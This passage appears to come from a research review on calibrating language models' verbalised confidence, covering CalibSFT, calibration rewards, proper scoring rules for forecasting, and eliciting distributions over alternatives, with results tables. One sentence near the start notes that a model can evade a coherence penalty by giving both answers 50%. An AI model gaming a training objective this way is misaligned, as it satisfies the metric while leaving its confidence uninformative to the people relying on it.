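Adding this penalty to the rest of the method cut ECE on MMLU, which was also unseen in training, from 0.143 to 0.056 for Gemma and from 0.233 to 0.086 for Llama-3.1-8B. The penalty needs the other parts of the method because a model can avoid it by giving both answers 50%. When the penalty was the only confidence target, Llama's ECE on trivia rose from 0.133 to 0.325. After the full training, the models' confidence fell, as it should, when padding replaced the answer.

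Newer reasoning models are harder to correct if they almost never write low numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and wrong answers also got mostly high numbers.

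Reinforcement learning has trouble changing this because it learns from what the model writes. If πᵢ is the probability of writing confidence value i, the push on that value is

push = πᵢ × (average reward for value i − average reward over all values)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99% of runs and "40%" in the rest. With the Brier score as the reward, training pushes the model towards "40%" with a strength of 0.003. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. ConfTuner's loss also gives a weak push when the model writes one value almost every time, but it takes every confidence level into account at each step, whereas reinforcement learning depends on which values the model happens to write.

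Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore first teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values, in a stage called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence to the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that were correct and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. If 60% were correct, the target is 80% for a correct response and 30% for an incorrect one. They then train the model on an equal number of responses for each target value, and it learns the reasoning only from correct responses.

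The table shows Qwen3-8B's averages over eight mathematics datasets and eight datasets on other subjects. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE. The calibration reward comes from Damani and colleagues.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 / 0.344 | 0.657 / 0.469 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.732 / 0.315 | 0.642 / 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 / 0.142 | 0.612 / 0.255 |
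| Calibration reward only | 0.824 / 0.145 | 0.694 / 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.863 / 0.086 | 0.713 / 0.182 |

Rewarding Qwen3-8B only for right answers barely changed its stated confidence. This is consistent with the point that such a reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and is evidence against the stronger claim that it pushes the confidence up. However, Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training, so an earlier stage could have inflated its confidence.

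On other subjects, CalibSFT alone roughly halved ECE but lowered AUROC, and it mostly taught the model to write lower numbers. The calibration reward improved AUROC on both groups of questions, so a narrow range of starting values slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Starting with CalibSFT improved average AUROC and ECE for all five calibration methods the researchers tried. But CalibSFT also gives the model extra information about which answers were right, so the wider range of numbers may not explain all of the improvement.

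Training models to forecast real events also improved their calibration more than their ability to tell which events would happen. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different proper scoring rule each time. On 965 new questions, training with the logarithmic score reduced ECE from 0.110 to 0.043 but raised AUROC only from 0.725 to 0.741. Training with the Brier score gave an ECE of 0.057 and an AUROC of 0.751. Only 28.5% of the events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. This may be because the original model's probabilities were pulled towards 50%, or because it tended to expect events to happen.

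### Why a list of alternatives helps

If models produce stated numbers by imitating text, asking for a distribution over options helps because the model then imitates a different kind of text. A person who divides 100% among five options can't give each one 95%. ECE should then improve where the model was overconfident, while AUROC should hardly change, as happened with Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions.

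If the problem is that models don't consider rival answers, asking for a list should also raise AUROC, as it did for GPT-4.1. Most of that gain came from asking for one more guess. This explanation also predicts a smaller benefit for models that already explore alternatives in their reasoning, and little or none where plausible rivals are hard to produce. GPT-5-mini's gains were smaller, and Qwen3-4B did worse with a list on competition mathematics. The coherence penalty that Seo and colleagues used in training also fits this explanation, because it teaches a model to lower its confidence in one answer as it raises its confidence in a rival.

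A pull towards a default makes a more exact prediction. If the sampler's prior adds β cases to every option on a list, the mean judgment becomes

(Np + β) / (N + Kβ)

The total is now 1, and each face of the die gets exactly 1/6. However, with N = 10 and β = 1, an outcome whose underlying probability is 60% gets 44% on a list of six, but 58% when asked about alone. Dividing the separate judgments by their total also gives 44%, so on this account software could produce the same distribution from separate answers. In the three-label test by Li, He and Li, normalised separate answers still differed from the joint distribution by about 9 points per label, both for Jev and for Qwen's token probabilities. A simple pull therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for those two.

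If stated probabilities are unreliable because training rewards guessing, that gives no reason to expect a list to help, but it does suggest that the format should matter less once training rewards accurate confidence. The format did matter less after Qwen3-4B was trained with the calibration reward, but only on questions like those in its training.
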